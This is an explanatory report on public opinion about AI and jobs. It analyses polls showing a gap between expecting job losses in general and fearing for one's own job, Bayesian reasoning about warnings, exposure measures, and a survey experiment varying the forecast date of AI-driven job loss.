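# Why warnings about AI economic disruption often fail to persuade the public

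## What it means for a warning to persuade

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking over work people used to do for pay. The fear of it is about as old as the factory. *What is Work For* (Jacobs, 2026) recounts that the economist David Ricardo thought replacing human labor with machinery often hurt the workers concerned, and that in 1927 the US labor secretary, James Davis, was asking whether mechanization simply dispensed with workers. Jobs persisted, and many social scientists came to dismiss the fear as the "Luddite fallacy", the supposed mistake of believing that more productive machines destroy more work than they create. The current fear is about artificial intelligence, which researchers, economists and heads of AI companies have warned could soon displace many workers.

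Most Americans already believe that AI will reduce the number of jobs, but far fewer workers worry about their own. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 70 percent of US adults expected advances in AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, while 7 percent expected an increase. Among employed adults, 30 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48 percent were not concerned at all. Other polls found similar results. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 percent expected fewer jobs, and Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried about theirs. The difference between how many people expect AI to harm workers in general and how many expect it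 to harm them is called the personal-general gap.

The gap need not be a contradiction. If AI were going to remove one job in ten, every worker could correctly predict fewer jobs, and nine in ten could correctly expect to keep their own. Quinnipiac also asked for a prediction in one question and about concern in the other, and a worker two years from retirement may expect their job to disappear without minding much.

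### Five things a warning can change

A warning about AI and jobs usually bundles several claims, and a listener can accept some of them and shrug at the rest. "Did it persuade?" can mean a change in any of these:

- the belief that AI can do the work, or soon will;
- the belief that the economy as a whole will lose jobs;
- the belief that the listener's own job will go;
- the belief about when this will happen;
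- the willingness to support a policy (retraining programs, a universal basic income, limits on automation) or to act personally, for instance by learning another trade.

People can accept one part of a warning about AI without accepting another. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 percent expected AI to cut US jobs within ten years, yet Americans still rated AI worse than people at every task Gallup had asked about in both 2023 and 2026. The two views are consistent, because an employer may prefer a worse worker that costs almost nothing, and a machine that does a job badly in 2026 may do it well in 2030. Similarly, Pew asked about the next twenty years, so respondents who foresaw fewer jobs did not necessarily expect the losses soon.

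Experiments show the same separation after people read a warning. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans texts announcing AI-driven job loss. Taken together, the texts raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers, reviews earlier work with different results. Golin and Rauh found that information about automation increased support for redistribution but had limited effects on people's intentions to retrain, whereas Lergetporer and colleagues found that workers revised their training plans after learning how automatable their occupations were. "Willingness to act" is therefore a loose category that covers different decisions, such as voting for a program and enrolling in one.

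### How a survey experiment works

Polls measure what people believe at a given moment but cannot show where those beliefs came from. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac found that the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share of employed adults concerned about their own job rose from 21 to 30 percent. Warnings may have caused these increases, but so may firsthand experience, since the share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent over the same period. Polls also cannot show that the warnings failed, because concern might have risen less, or not at all, without them.

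Comparing people who have heard warnings with people who have not does not fix this, because people who follow news about AI differ from others in many other ways. Jacobs had a similar problem in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Workers who thought AI more likely to automate their job would quit for a smaller guaranteed income, lower by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. The threat might weaken people's attachment to their work, but Jacobs points out that pessimists might both settle for less and expect the worst from AI.

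A survey experiment gets around the difficulty by randomly assigning people either to read the message or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something neutral. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, occupation, politics and general pessimism, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into a control group and three groups whose texts dated the job losses to 2026, 2030 or 2060.

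Such a study can find "no effect" because the message pushed people in opposite directions, as Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021) explain in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*. Suppose half the sample thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of taking their job, the other half thinks 50 percent, and the message reports an expert estimate of 30 percent. If everyone moves halfway toward that estimate, the low group rises to 20 percent and the high group falls to 40. The average stays at 30, although every respondent changed their mind. Haaland and colleagues therefore see good reason to ask for beliefs before the message as well as after it.

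Sample size is the other major limitation. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, two groups of that size must differ by nearly six percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the three groups that read a text, pooled together, with the control group lowers that threshold to a little under five points. A null result at this scale is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

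Wording can also mislead, because two respondents who both pick "somewhat worried" may have quite different odds in mind. For this reason, Haaland and colleagues see advantages in asking for probabilities, though they concede that many people find them hard. A text may also just remind respondents of a fear they already had, or lead them to give the answer they think the researchers want. Finally, reading one paragraph once in an online questionnaire is a poor substitute for seeing two years of headlines.

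### How far a warning should move a sensible listener

Whether a warning persuaded people is a separate question from whether it should have. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will soon displace a large number of workers, and a speaker warns that it will. To revise that estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, the listener also needs to estimate how likely the speaker would be to give this warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. Suppose those chances are 90 percent and 50 percent.

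Now imagine 1,000 situations like this. The danger is real in 50 of them, and the speaker warns in 45 of those. In the other 950 there is no danger, but the speaker warns in 475. Having heard the warning, the listener must be in one of 520 situations, and in only 45 of these is the danger real:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.045 / 0.520 ≈ 9 percent

The listener's confidence that the warning is right has risen from 5 percent to about 9 percent, so they can reasonably still think it is probably wrong.

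Suppose instead that the speaker is more restrained and would warn only one time in ten when there was no danger. The harmless situations now yield 95 warnings instead of 475, and the listener's belief rises to 45 out of 140, or about 32 percent. The same warning, word for word, is now several times stronger as evidence because the speaker would be less likely to give it if there were no danger.

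Warning more reliably when the danger is real helps little by comparison. If the speaker who warns half the time when there is no danger always warned when there was one, instead of 90 percent of the time, the listener's estimate of the probability of danger would be 9.5 percent instead of 8.7. If a second restrained speaker warns on independent grounds, the listener's estimate should rise from 32 percent to 81. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, it should stay at 32. Ten speakers who share the same evidence and the same interests count for little more than one.

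A real listener would get these numbers partly from the past, since a record of false alarms (warnings that were not followed by the event they announced) is evidence of how readily people of this kind warn. They would also come from source credibility, meaning how competent and disinterested the speaker seems. Listeners will disagree on both counts, and Haaland and colleagues note that trust in information can vary with a person's prior beliefs and with the identity of the sender. The same sentence can thus rightly change one person's belief a lot and another's hardly at all. Because the arithmetic doesn't correct bad estimates, a listener can also abuse the rule by deciding, just because the news is unwelcome, that the speaker always exaggerates.

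Whether people act on a warning also depends on what acting would cost and how much they think it would help. For example, a retraining course might cost $2,000 and save a displaced worker $30,000 in lost earnings. At a 5 percent chance of displacement, the expected saving is $1,500, which is less than the course costs. At 9 percent it is $2,700, so the course is worth taking. A warning that raised a worker's estimate from 5 to 9 percent would therefore be enough to change what the worker should do, even though the worker would still think displacement unlikely. But a worker who thinks the course is useless will skip it even when certain of losing the job. Similarly, people may oppose a policy because they doubt it would work, so low support for it is poor evidence that they disbelieve the danger.

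### Exposure, and the step from capability to jobs

Many warnings about AI and work rest on estimates of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up. The common measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The researchers and the language model GPT-4 went through a US government database of occupations and judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes at the same quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if it would take additional software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. A later version of the index weights the scores by working time, so a job with 40 percent of its hours on tasks scoring 1, 40 percent on tasks scoring 0.5 and the rest on tasks scoring 0 has an exposure of 0.6.

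An exposure score of 0.6 does not mean that 60 percent of the job will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that about 19 percent could have at least half affected. They did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, or predict when these effects would occur. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) say more bluntly in *Who Counts as Exposed* that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a forecast of wages.

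They also show that changing the 0.5 can change whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark. The 0.5 is the credit given to a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet, and they argue that no data can settle how large that credit should be. The original study includes two very different figures that a headline could accurately report. Based on human ratings, only 3 percent of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to language models as they stood, but up to 49 percent had at least half exposed once the raters allowed for additional software and other kinds of generative AI.

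Exposure, then, is a claim about what AI can do. An employment forecast also depends on whether firms adopt the technology, what they do with the time saved, and how quickly people who lose their jobs find others. If translators work twice as fast, their number stays the same if customers buy twice as much translation and halves if customers buy no more than before. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the path from AI capabilities through displacement and job search to unemployment. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030.

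In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the tasks AI could do with the tasks people used it for at work. Based on 2023 scores, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but work-related use of Claude covered only 33 percent. The 33 percent understates AI use overall because Anthropic sees only its own customers. Authorizing drug refills for pharmacies counts as fully exposed, yet Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a human check can all limit feasible uses. As of March 2026, Anthropic had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed occupations seemed to have slowed. The paper also cites an earlier estimate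 that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

Experts also separate forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, where "moderate" meant AI completing coding tasks that would take a person five days. Yet their forecasts for economic growth and employment in 2030 stayed close to existing trends. They cited the decades it took for electrification and personal computers to raise productivity, and shortages of energy and chips. They expected a larger change by 2050, with labor force participation falling to 58 percent from 62.6 percent in 2025. When asked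 to assume rapid progress, they lowered the 2050 forecast to 55 percent and attributed about half of the decline from 2025, some 10 million jobs, to AI.

The researchers' working paper of the same title attributes most of the disagreement among experts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less of it to different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. The general public put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 59 percent, almost the same as the economists did. People who warn mainly about how capable AI is becoming are therefore arguing a point that much of their audience already accepts. They still need to explain why more capable AI would lead to lost jobs.

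## Polls: many expect AI to cut jobs, fewer expect to lose their own

Years before the current warnings, most Americans already expected AI to cut jobs. A Northeastern University and Gallup mail survey of 3,297 US adults in the fall of 2017 found that 73 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. About three in four also agreed that AI would fundamentally change work and life within ten years, and 77 percent of those still expected the change to be mostly or very positive. Only 23 percent of employed respondents worried about losing their own job to the technology. The gap between expecting job losses in general and fearing for one's own job therefore predates ChatGPT and the warnings of 2025 and 2026.

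### What people expect for the country

The Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, with "will not make much difference" and "not sure" as the other options. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, when 3,488 adults answered. In both years, 5 percent expected more jobs. The rise in the share expecting fewer jobs was largest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent, compared with 58 to 63 percent among people 65 and older.

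Two other pollsters that repeated their questions also found a larger share of people expecting AI to cut jobs than before. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks whether advances in AI will probably mean fewer job opportunities, more, or little change. The share expecting fewer rose by 14 percentage points in eleven months. Gallup asks how AI will affect the number of US jobs over the next ten years. The share expecting a reduction was 75 percent in earlier surveys, 73 percent in 2025 and 79 percent in 2026.

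The 73 percent from 2017 and Pew's 71 percent can't show whether opinion has changed in nine years, because the surveys asked different questions. The 2017 survey asked whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created, while Pew asks about the total number of jobs in twenty years and lets people say they are unsure. Long-running comparable polls about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026).

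Wording also complicates comparisons between countries. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024, and 40.9 percent thought AI would lead to a major increase in unemployment. That is far below Pew's 64 percent from the same summer, but the Swedish question set a higher bar, since a country can have somewhat fewer jobs without mass unemployment. The researchers also sorted respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. About one in five of the largest group, the optimists, expected mass unemployment, compared with 70 percent of the second largest, which saw both benefits and dangers in AI. None of the survey's six scenarios concerned the respondent's own job.

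Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 64 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the US-based AI experts it sampled. Warnings from the field therefore did not need to persuade most of the public to expect job losses.

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), an Axios article from October 2026, reported an online poll of more than 7,300 adults by the research firm CivicScience. Subtracting negative answers from positive ones gave a score of +10 on whether AI would speed up economic growth and −30.4 on whether it would create more jobs. The scores show that people can expect growth without expecting more jobs. Berkowitz read the difference as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and individually, but the number of jobs in a country is also a collective matter, and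 none of the index's six measures covers the respondent's own job.

*Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) draws on a Pew survey of 5,062 adults. In the survey, 48 percent were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs, up from 27 percent in July 2022, and half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may be reducing confidence in the labor market, but they also describe very few layoffs and weak hiring, conditions that would worry job seekers whether or not AI contributed to them.

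### What people expect for themselves

Gallup has the longest record on people's own jobs. It asks employed adults whether they are worried about several things "happening to you, personally, in the near future," including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology." According to Gallup (2023), 13 percent were worried in 2017, when the wording was slightly different, and between 15 and 17 percent were worried from 2018 to 2021. The figure reached 22 percent in 2023, the first reading after ChatGPT's release. It fell to 20 percent in 2025, and Saad reported 27 percent for 2026.

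Each of these readings comes from a small sample. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults that August, of whom 507 were employed. Chance alone can produce a difference of five or six points between two polls of that size, so the latest rise of seven points is probably real but might be a good deal smaller or larger. In August 2009, just after the worst recession in decades, 31 percent of workers in the same poll series worried about a layoff. Worry about obsolescence in 2026 was not far below that, even though layoffs were rare that year.

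Quinnipiac University asks employed adults, "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete?" The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24 percent in May 2023, 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026, when 800 employed adults answered. Both series dip in 2025 and then rise steeply, so the rise is less likely to be a fluke in either one.

Other polls in 2026 put the figure much higher or much lower. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults that finished on June 8. Three days later the same polling company began interviewing 1,533 members of the US labor force for Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), commissioned by a progressive economic policy group. Gallup had polled 3,717 employed adults in February, according to Carrier Management (2026),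 an insurance trade publication, and SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reported what they expected over five years. The answers run from 53 percent down to 6:

| Poll | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, June 2026 | They worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | 53% of adults |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 30% of the employed |
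| Saad, August 2026 | They worry that technology will make their job obsolete in the near future | 27% of the employed |
| SAN, February 2026 | They think AI or automation is likely to eliminate their job within five years | 18% of the employed |
| Ipsos, June 2026 | "AI will replace my job" is closest to their view | 6% of the employed |

Poll results vary partly because some questions ask about the respondent's own job and others ask about the whole household. If 30 percent of workers fear for their own jobs, and spouses' fears are unrelated, then at least one partner is afraid in 51 percent of two-earner couples (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Spouses probably share some of their views, which would lower that figure, but people will still report more fear when asked about the whole household than when asked about one job.

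The rest comes mostly from the difference between fearing something and predicting it. Ipsos made people choose the statement closest to their view. Six percent expected AI to replace them, 34 percent thought it would improve their job, 24 percent thought it would make the job harder or less satisfying without replacing them, and 34 percent expected no effect. A worker who sees a one-in-four chance of replacement would sensibly pick one of the other answers, but could still tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned. The 6 percent therefore doesn't prove complacency, nor does the 53 percent prove panic, because both figures depend on the question as much as on public opinion.

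The size of the personal-general gap therefore varies. It was 40 points in Quinnipiac's March poll, but it shrinks when the two questions match. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years and its impact "on you, personally," with the same answer options. Forty percent expected a negative impact on society and 31 percent expected one on themselves, a gap of nine points. More people were unsure about themselves (19 percent) than about society (13 percent). These questions cover all of AI's effects, so they cannot replace matching questions about work, but they suggest that mismatched wording accounts for some of Quinnipiac's 40-point gap.

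### Whether the gap is a mistake

Suppose again that AI will remove one job in ten, this time among 1,000 workers whose risks differ. Two hundred work in vulnerable occupations and each have a 30 percent chance of losing their job, which adds up to 60 expected losses. The other 800 each have a 5 percent chance, which adds up to 40. If everyone knows these figures, all 1,000 will tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs. If people call themselves concerned when their own chance is at least 10 percent, only the 200 will do so. The poll will then show an 80-point gap between the 100 percent who expect job losses and the 20 percent who fear for their own jobs, even though everyone has judged the risks correctly.

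Now suppose each worker underestimates their own risk by half. The vulnerable workers think they have a 15 percent chance of losing their jobs, and the others think they have a 2.5 percent chance. Together they now expect 50 losses instead of 100. But 15 percent is still above the threshold for concern and 2.5 percent is still below it, so the pollster still reports that 20 percent are concerned. The pollster therefore can't tell from a yes-or-no question about concern whether workers are underestimating their risk.

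Asking for numbers could. If people are right about their own risks, the average of those risks has to equal the share of workers who lose their jobs. A survey would need to ask every worker both for their own chance and for the share of workers they expect to be displaced, over the same period, and compare the averages. None of the polls above does this. (Workers who do give a number put their own chance of losing their job to AI at about 20 percent on average, which would be too low only if AI were to displace more than a fifth of them.)

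Both answers can also be right if employers shed jobs without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people retire or by hiring fewer graduates. The number of jobs then falls while almost everyone who has one keeps it, and the people who lose out are those looking for their first job. The low layoffs and weak hiring that Brown and Rothschild describe fit this pattern, whatever their cause. So does the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 81 percent of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers.

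### Why people might rate their own risk lower

The simplest explanation is that some people's risk really is lower. In *Substance or Spectacle*, an analysis of Pew data, Ford (2026) compared employed adults who held the same view about AI's effect on workers in general. Those aged 50 to 64 were about ten percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major effect on themselves, and those over 65 were about twenty points less likely. People close to retirement have fewer working years left in which AI could affect their jobs. People in information technology were about sixteen points more likely to expect a major effect on themselves than people in hospitality.

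But workers' worry does not closely match their exposure to AI. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 32 percent of workers with a high school education or less worried that their jobs would become obsolete, compared with 20 percent of college graduates, even though language models were already better suited to the graduates' paperwork than to most manual jobs. Gallup interviewed only 78 workers in the less educated group, so the difference is uncertain, but a 2017 mail survey of 2,871 workers found a similar one, 28 percent compared with 15 percent. Less educated workers may also have been thinking about how hard it would be to find another job, which measures of exposure leave out.

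Optimism bias is the tendency to rate one's own chance of misfortune below that of similar people. In a classic 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism because the students could not, on average, be luckier than their own class. Ford adds that the bias survives when people learn the true base rates. If that holds for AI, a warning could raise a worker's estimate of national job losses while barely changing their estimate of their own risk.

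The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that asking people to compare their own risk with the average can make accurate people look optimistic. Suppose that in a group of 100, ten people have a 55 percent chance of suffering a misfortune and ninety have a 5 percent chance, so the average is 10 percent. Everyone rates their risk against the average on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The ninety correctly answer −1. The ten correctly answer +3, the top of the scale, although their risk is more than five times the average. The mean answer is −0.6, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the group is too optimistic. This error can occur when a misfortune is rare and strikes a minority hard, which is how many forecasts describe AI's effect on jobs.

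Harris and Hahn's objection weakens the evidence for optimism bias but does not disprove the bias. The AI polls did not use Weinstein's test, which would have meant asking workers to compare themselves with similar workers. So even if the bias is universal, these polls cannot measure how much of the gap it explains.

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described a related idea, the third-person effect. People tend to think that propaganda, advertising and other harmful influences work on others more than on themselves. Ford treats this as another sign of a fixed habit of seeing oneself as less vulnerable. The analogy with jobs is loose, though. People may reasonably believe they are shrewd enough to resist advertising better than most, but being shrewd doesn't protect them from an employer who replaces them with cheaper software.

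Lastly, people may not be able to picture how AI would affect their own job. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The news has far more examples of mass layoffs than of AI taking over the duties of a particular worker, such as a payroll clerk. The pictures people do have can also mislead them. Gallup reported that in the 2017 survey, 62 percent of those who expected net job losses thought construction or manufacturing would be among the first to lose jobs, while 9 percent thought so of law and public policy. A paralegal who felt safe that year was probably picturing robots and had little reason to foresee a program that drafts contracts.

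### Ford's attempt to tell the explanations apart

Economist George Ford tried to separate these explanations in a July 2026 policy bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, using Pew data from December 2022. Pew had asked employed adults whether AI would have a major, minor or no impact over the next twenty years, first on workers generally and then on them personally. Ford dropped people who were unsure or had missing data, which left about 5,100 workers. Of these, 71 percent expected a major impact on workers generally, and 40 percent expected one on themselves.

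Ford's equation relates the two answers:

personal = θ × societal + controls + error

Here "societal" is 1 if the worker expects a major impact on workers generally and 0 otherwise, and "personal" is 1 if the worker expects a major impact on themselves. The controls include age, income, education and industry. The coefficient θ (theta), which Ford calls the translation rate, compares workers who expect a major impact on workers generally with otherwise similar workers who don't. It is the difference between the shares of each group who expect a major impact on themselves. If everyone in the first group expected one and nobody in the second did, θ would be 1. Ford's estimate was about 0.45.

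Ford explains why a translation rate below 1 cannot prove that workers are in denial. Suppose 70 of 100 workers expect AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and 35 of those 70 (50 percent) also expect one on themselves. Of the other 30, three (10 percent) expect a major impact on themselves. The translation rate is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. AI might transform the jobs of exactly the 38 workers who expect it, in which case everyone judged their own job correctly. Or it might transform the jobs of 60 of the first 70, including the 35 who expect it, in which case 25 are in denial. The survey answers are the same in both cases, and in 2022 nobody could know which jobs AI would transform by 2042.

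So Ford looked at how the rate changes with experience of AI. If people underrate their own risk because they can't picture it, those who use AI often should have a clearer picture and a higher rate. If people go looking for reassurance, frequent users should have a lower one, because they have seen enough failures to tell themselves that AI could never do their job. If the discount is a fixed trait, experience should make no difference. To test this, Ford added a term for heavy users, weighting the light users so that they resembled the heavy ones in age, income, industry and the other controls:

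personal = θ × societal + λ × heavy + δ × (societal × heavy) + controls + error

The coefficient λ (lambda), which measures whether heavy users differ when they expect no major impact on workers, is practically zero. The coefficient δ (delta), which measures how much higher the translation rate is among heavy users, is 0.103, far more than chance would produce. The rate is about 0.41 for light users and 0.51 for heavy users in the paper's introduction, but 0.40 and 0.50 in its tables.

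Among workers who expected AI to have no major impact on workers generally, about 9 percent expected one on themselves, whether or not they were heavy users. Among those who did expect a major impact on workers generally, 49 percent of light users and 59 percent of heavy users expected one on themselves. Ford concludes that experience with AI makes the risk concrete, and that the gap between general and personal expectations is a "lagging indicator" that will close as more people use AI.

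That conclusion depends on what "use" meant in December 2022. Pew asked, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" Ford counted people who answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly" as heavy users. ChatGPT had been public for less than three weeks, and respondents could count a spam filter, a voice assistant or a feed of recommended videos if they knew it used AI. Ford's description of a worker who has watched the tools "stumble, hallucinate" and improve hardly fits most of them.

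Even in 2026, the question measured much more than chatbot use. When the Pew Research Center asked it again that February, 36 percent of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 16 percent used a chatbot that often. People who notice AI everywhere may well also expect it to affect their jobs. If so, their answers about use are another measure of their beliefs about AI, and Ford's result would show that people who see a lot of AI around them also expect it to affect their own future. Ford acknowledges a version of this problem, that workers who already connect AI with their job may use it more for that reason.

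The pattern could also arise because heavy users' jobs really are more exposed to AI. Ford argues that if this were the explanation, heavy users would expect a larger personal impact even when they expected little impact on workers generally, and they did not. But people who think AI will have little effect have no reason to fear it, however exposed their jobs are. Exposure would then raise the personal impact people expect only if they also expect a large general impact, the same pattern Ford found for heavy use. Ford concedes that the data cannot separate this explanation from his own, and that doing so would require a measure of exposure based on each occupation's tasks.

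Ford also treats expecting a "major impact," the wording of Pew's question, as concern, though a major impact can be welcome. A nurse who expects AI to take over charting counts as personally concerned in Ford's data, and so does a translator who expects to be out of work. The translation rate therefore describes how much people expect AI to change their working lives, for better or worse.

Newer evidence supports Ford on one point: Gallup also found more fear of displacement among frequent AI users, and its question was about losing a job. It is less clear whether the gap closes as use spreads. Use of AI tools rose considerably between April 2025 and March 2026, but Quinnipiac's gap widened from 35 points to 40. The share of people expecting fewer jobs in general rose by 14 points, while the share concerned about their own job rose by only nine. In relative terms, the gap narrowed. For every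 100 people who expected fewer jobs in general, there were about 38 concerned for their own in 2025 and about 43 in 2026.

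## An experiment that told people AI would take jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Concern about losing one's own job to AI rose between 2025 and 2026, but the polls cannot show whether warnings contributed. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether the date in a warning affects how people respond. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to read that experts expected job-replacing AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. The nearer dates raised neither worry about job loss nor support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. This contradicts a common assumption in policy debates that people would worry more, and ask more of government, if they understood how soon the change might come.

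### What people read and what they answered

In all three texts, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), experts predicted that progress in machine learning and robotics could let machines take over many kinds of jobs, including those of nurses, teachers, legal clerks and software engineers. Menon and Zhang called the technology "transformative AI", meaning AI able to replace human workers across most occupations. Only the year varied. For someone reading in March 2024, 2026 was about two years away and 2060 was thirty-six years away, when a 35-year-old reader would be 71 and probably retired.

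Afterwards, respondents estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on several policies, including more funding for AI research.

Comparing everyone who read a forecast with the control group shows whether the warning itself had an effect, and comparing the groups given different dates shows whether the year mattered.

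### What the texts changed

Taken together, the three texts raised readers' concern about technological unemployment, though UC Merced calls the increase modest. They did not change policy preferences.

The predicted year mattered much less, and not in the expected direction. Menon and Zhang wrote in their abstract, which UC Merced posted in October 2025, that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Only the 2060 text raised that concern significantly. The university's longer summary is inconsistent on this point, since it also attributes a slight increase in anxiety to shorter timelines, which the abstract does not support.

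The 2060 text could pass the test for statistical significance and the 2026 text fail it even if the two had nearly the same effect. That difference in significance is therefore not enough to support the conclusion in ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* that 2060 frightened people more than 2026 did. Suppose 40 percent of the control group were worried, compared with 44 percent of those who read about 2026 and 46 percent of those who read about 2060. With 610 people in each group, a gap of about five and a half points from the control group is significant at the usual standard, so the six-point rise for 2060 would be significant and the four-point rise for 2026 would not. Yet the two dated groups would differ by only two points, which chance could easily produce.

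The 2060 result could also be due to chance. The experiment compared three dates with the control group on worry and three policies, for twelve comparisons in total. If no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level would be about 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). The comparisons share a control group, so they are not independent and the real chance is somewhat lower, but one significant date among so many tests is still weak evidence.

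The texts barely changed people's own forecasts either. Readers predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their views on when job losses would occur were essentially unchanged, according to UC Merced.

Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation risks are "stubborn". The word fairly describes the answers, but it suggests that people should have changed their minds more. A sensible listener who thinks the speaker is quick to warn may revise their estimate by only a few points. They will probably still report the same level of worry and expect their job to last about as long as before. The survey cannot distinguish this person from one who ignored the text.

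### Why a nearer date was supposed to matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, from social psychology. According to *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, the theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem further away in time or space, less connected to themselves, or less likely. Psychologists call these forms of psychological distance. The theory suggests that people would think of a job loss thirty-six years away in general terms, such as "the future of work", but would associate one two years away with specifics like their mortgage or a conversation with their manager.

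For this idea to apply to warnings, a nearer date has to make the danger feel closer, the closeness has to make it more concrete, the concreteness has to cause more worry, and the worry has to increase demand for a policy. If every step worked, worry and policy support should have been highest among people who read about 2026, lower for 2030 and lowest for 2060. Menon and Zhang found no such order. They note that, in other research too, making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

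The result is evidence against using the whole chain as a guide for writing warnings, but it does not show which step failed. Even the basic effect of distance on thought was uncertain. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood pointed out in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* that the individual effects underlying the theory still needed precise estimates from large samples.

The theory can also accommodate the result, which makes it harder to refute. In the theory, likelihood is one kind of distance, so a forecast for 2026 is close in time but far away in likelihood for a reader who finds it far-fetched, and the two could cancel out. The theory would then lose its practical use, because a speaker who moves the date closer could no longer tell in advance whether the danger will feel nearer.

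### Was 2060 easier to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 text may have raised worry because people found its forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. They did not test this, and they list the credibility of expert forecasts among the things their design left out.

The suggestion has some logic. If a reader takes each date as a deadline, a forecast for 2060 can never be less likely than the same forecast for 2026, because anything that happens by 2026 has also happened by 2060. A reader might give the 2060 forecast a 50 percent chance and the 2026 forecast 3 percent. In early 2024, most people could see few signs that machines would be running their workplace within two years.

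But higher odds alone do not explain why people would worry more. ScienceBlog reported that the worry was about losing a job within the next decade, and someone who fully believed the 2060 date should have concluded that the decade to 2034 was fairly safe. The explanation therefore works only if people accepted the text's main claim, that machines can replace nurses and software engineers, while paying little attention to its date. That is possible, and it fits the pooled result, since reading any of the three texts raised concern. The year would then have mattered mainly by making the rest of the text sound sober or reckless.

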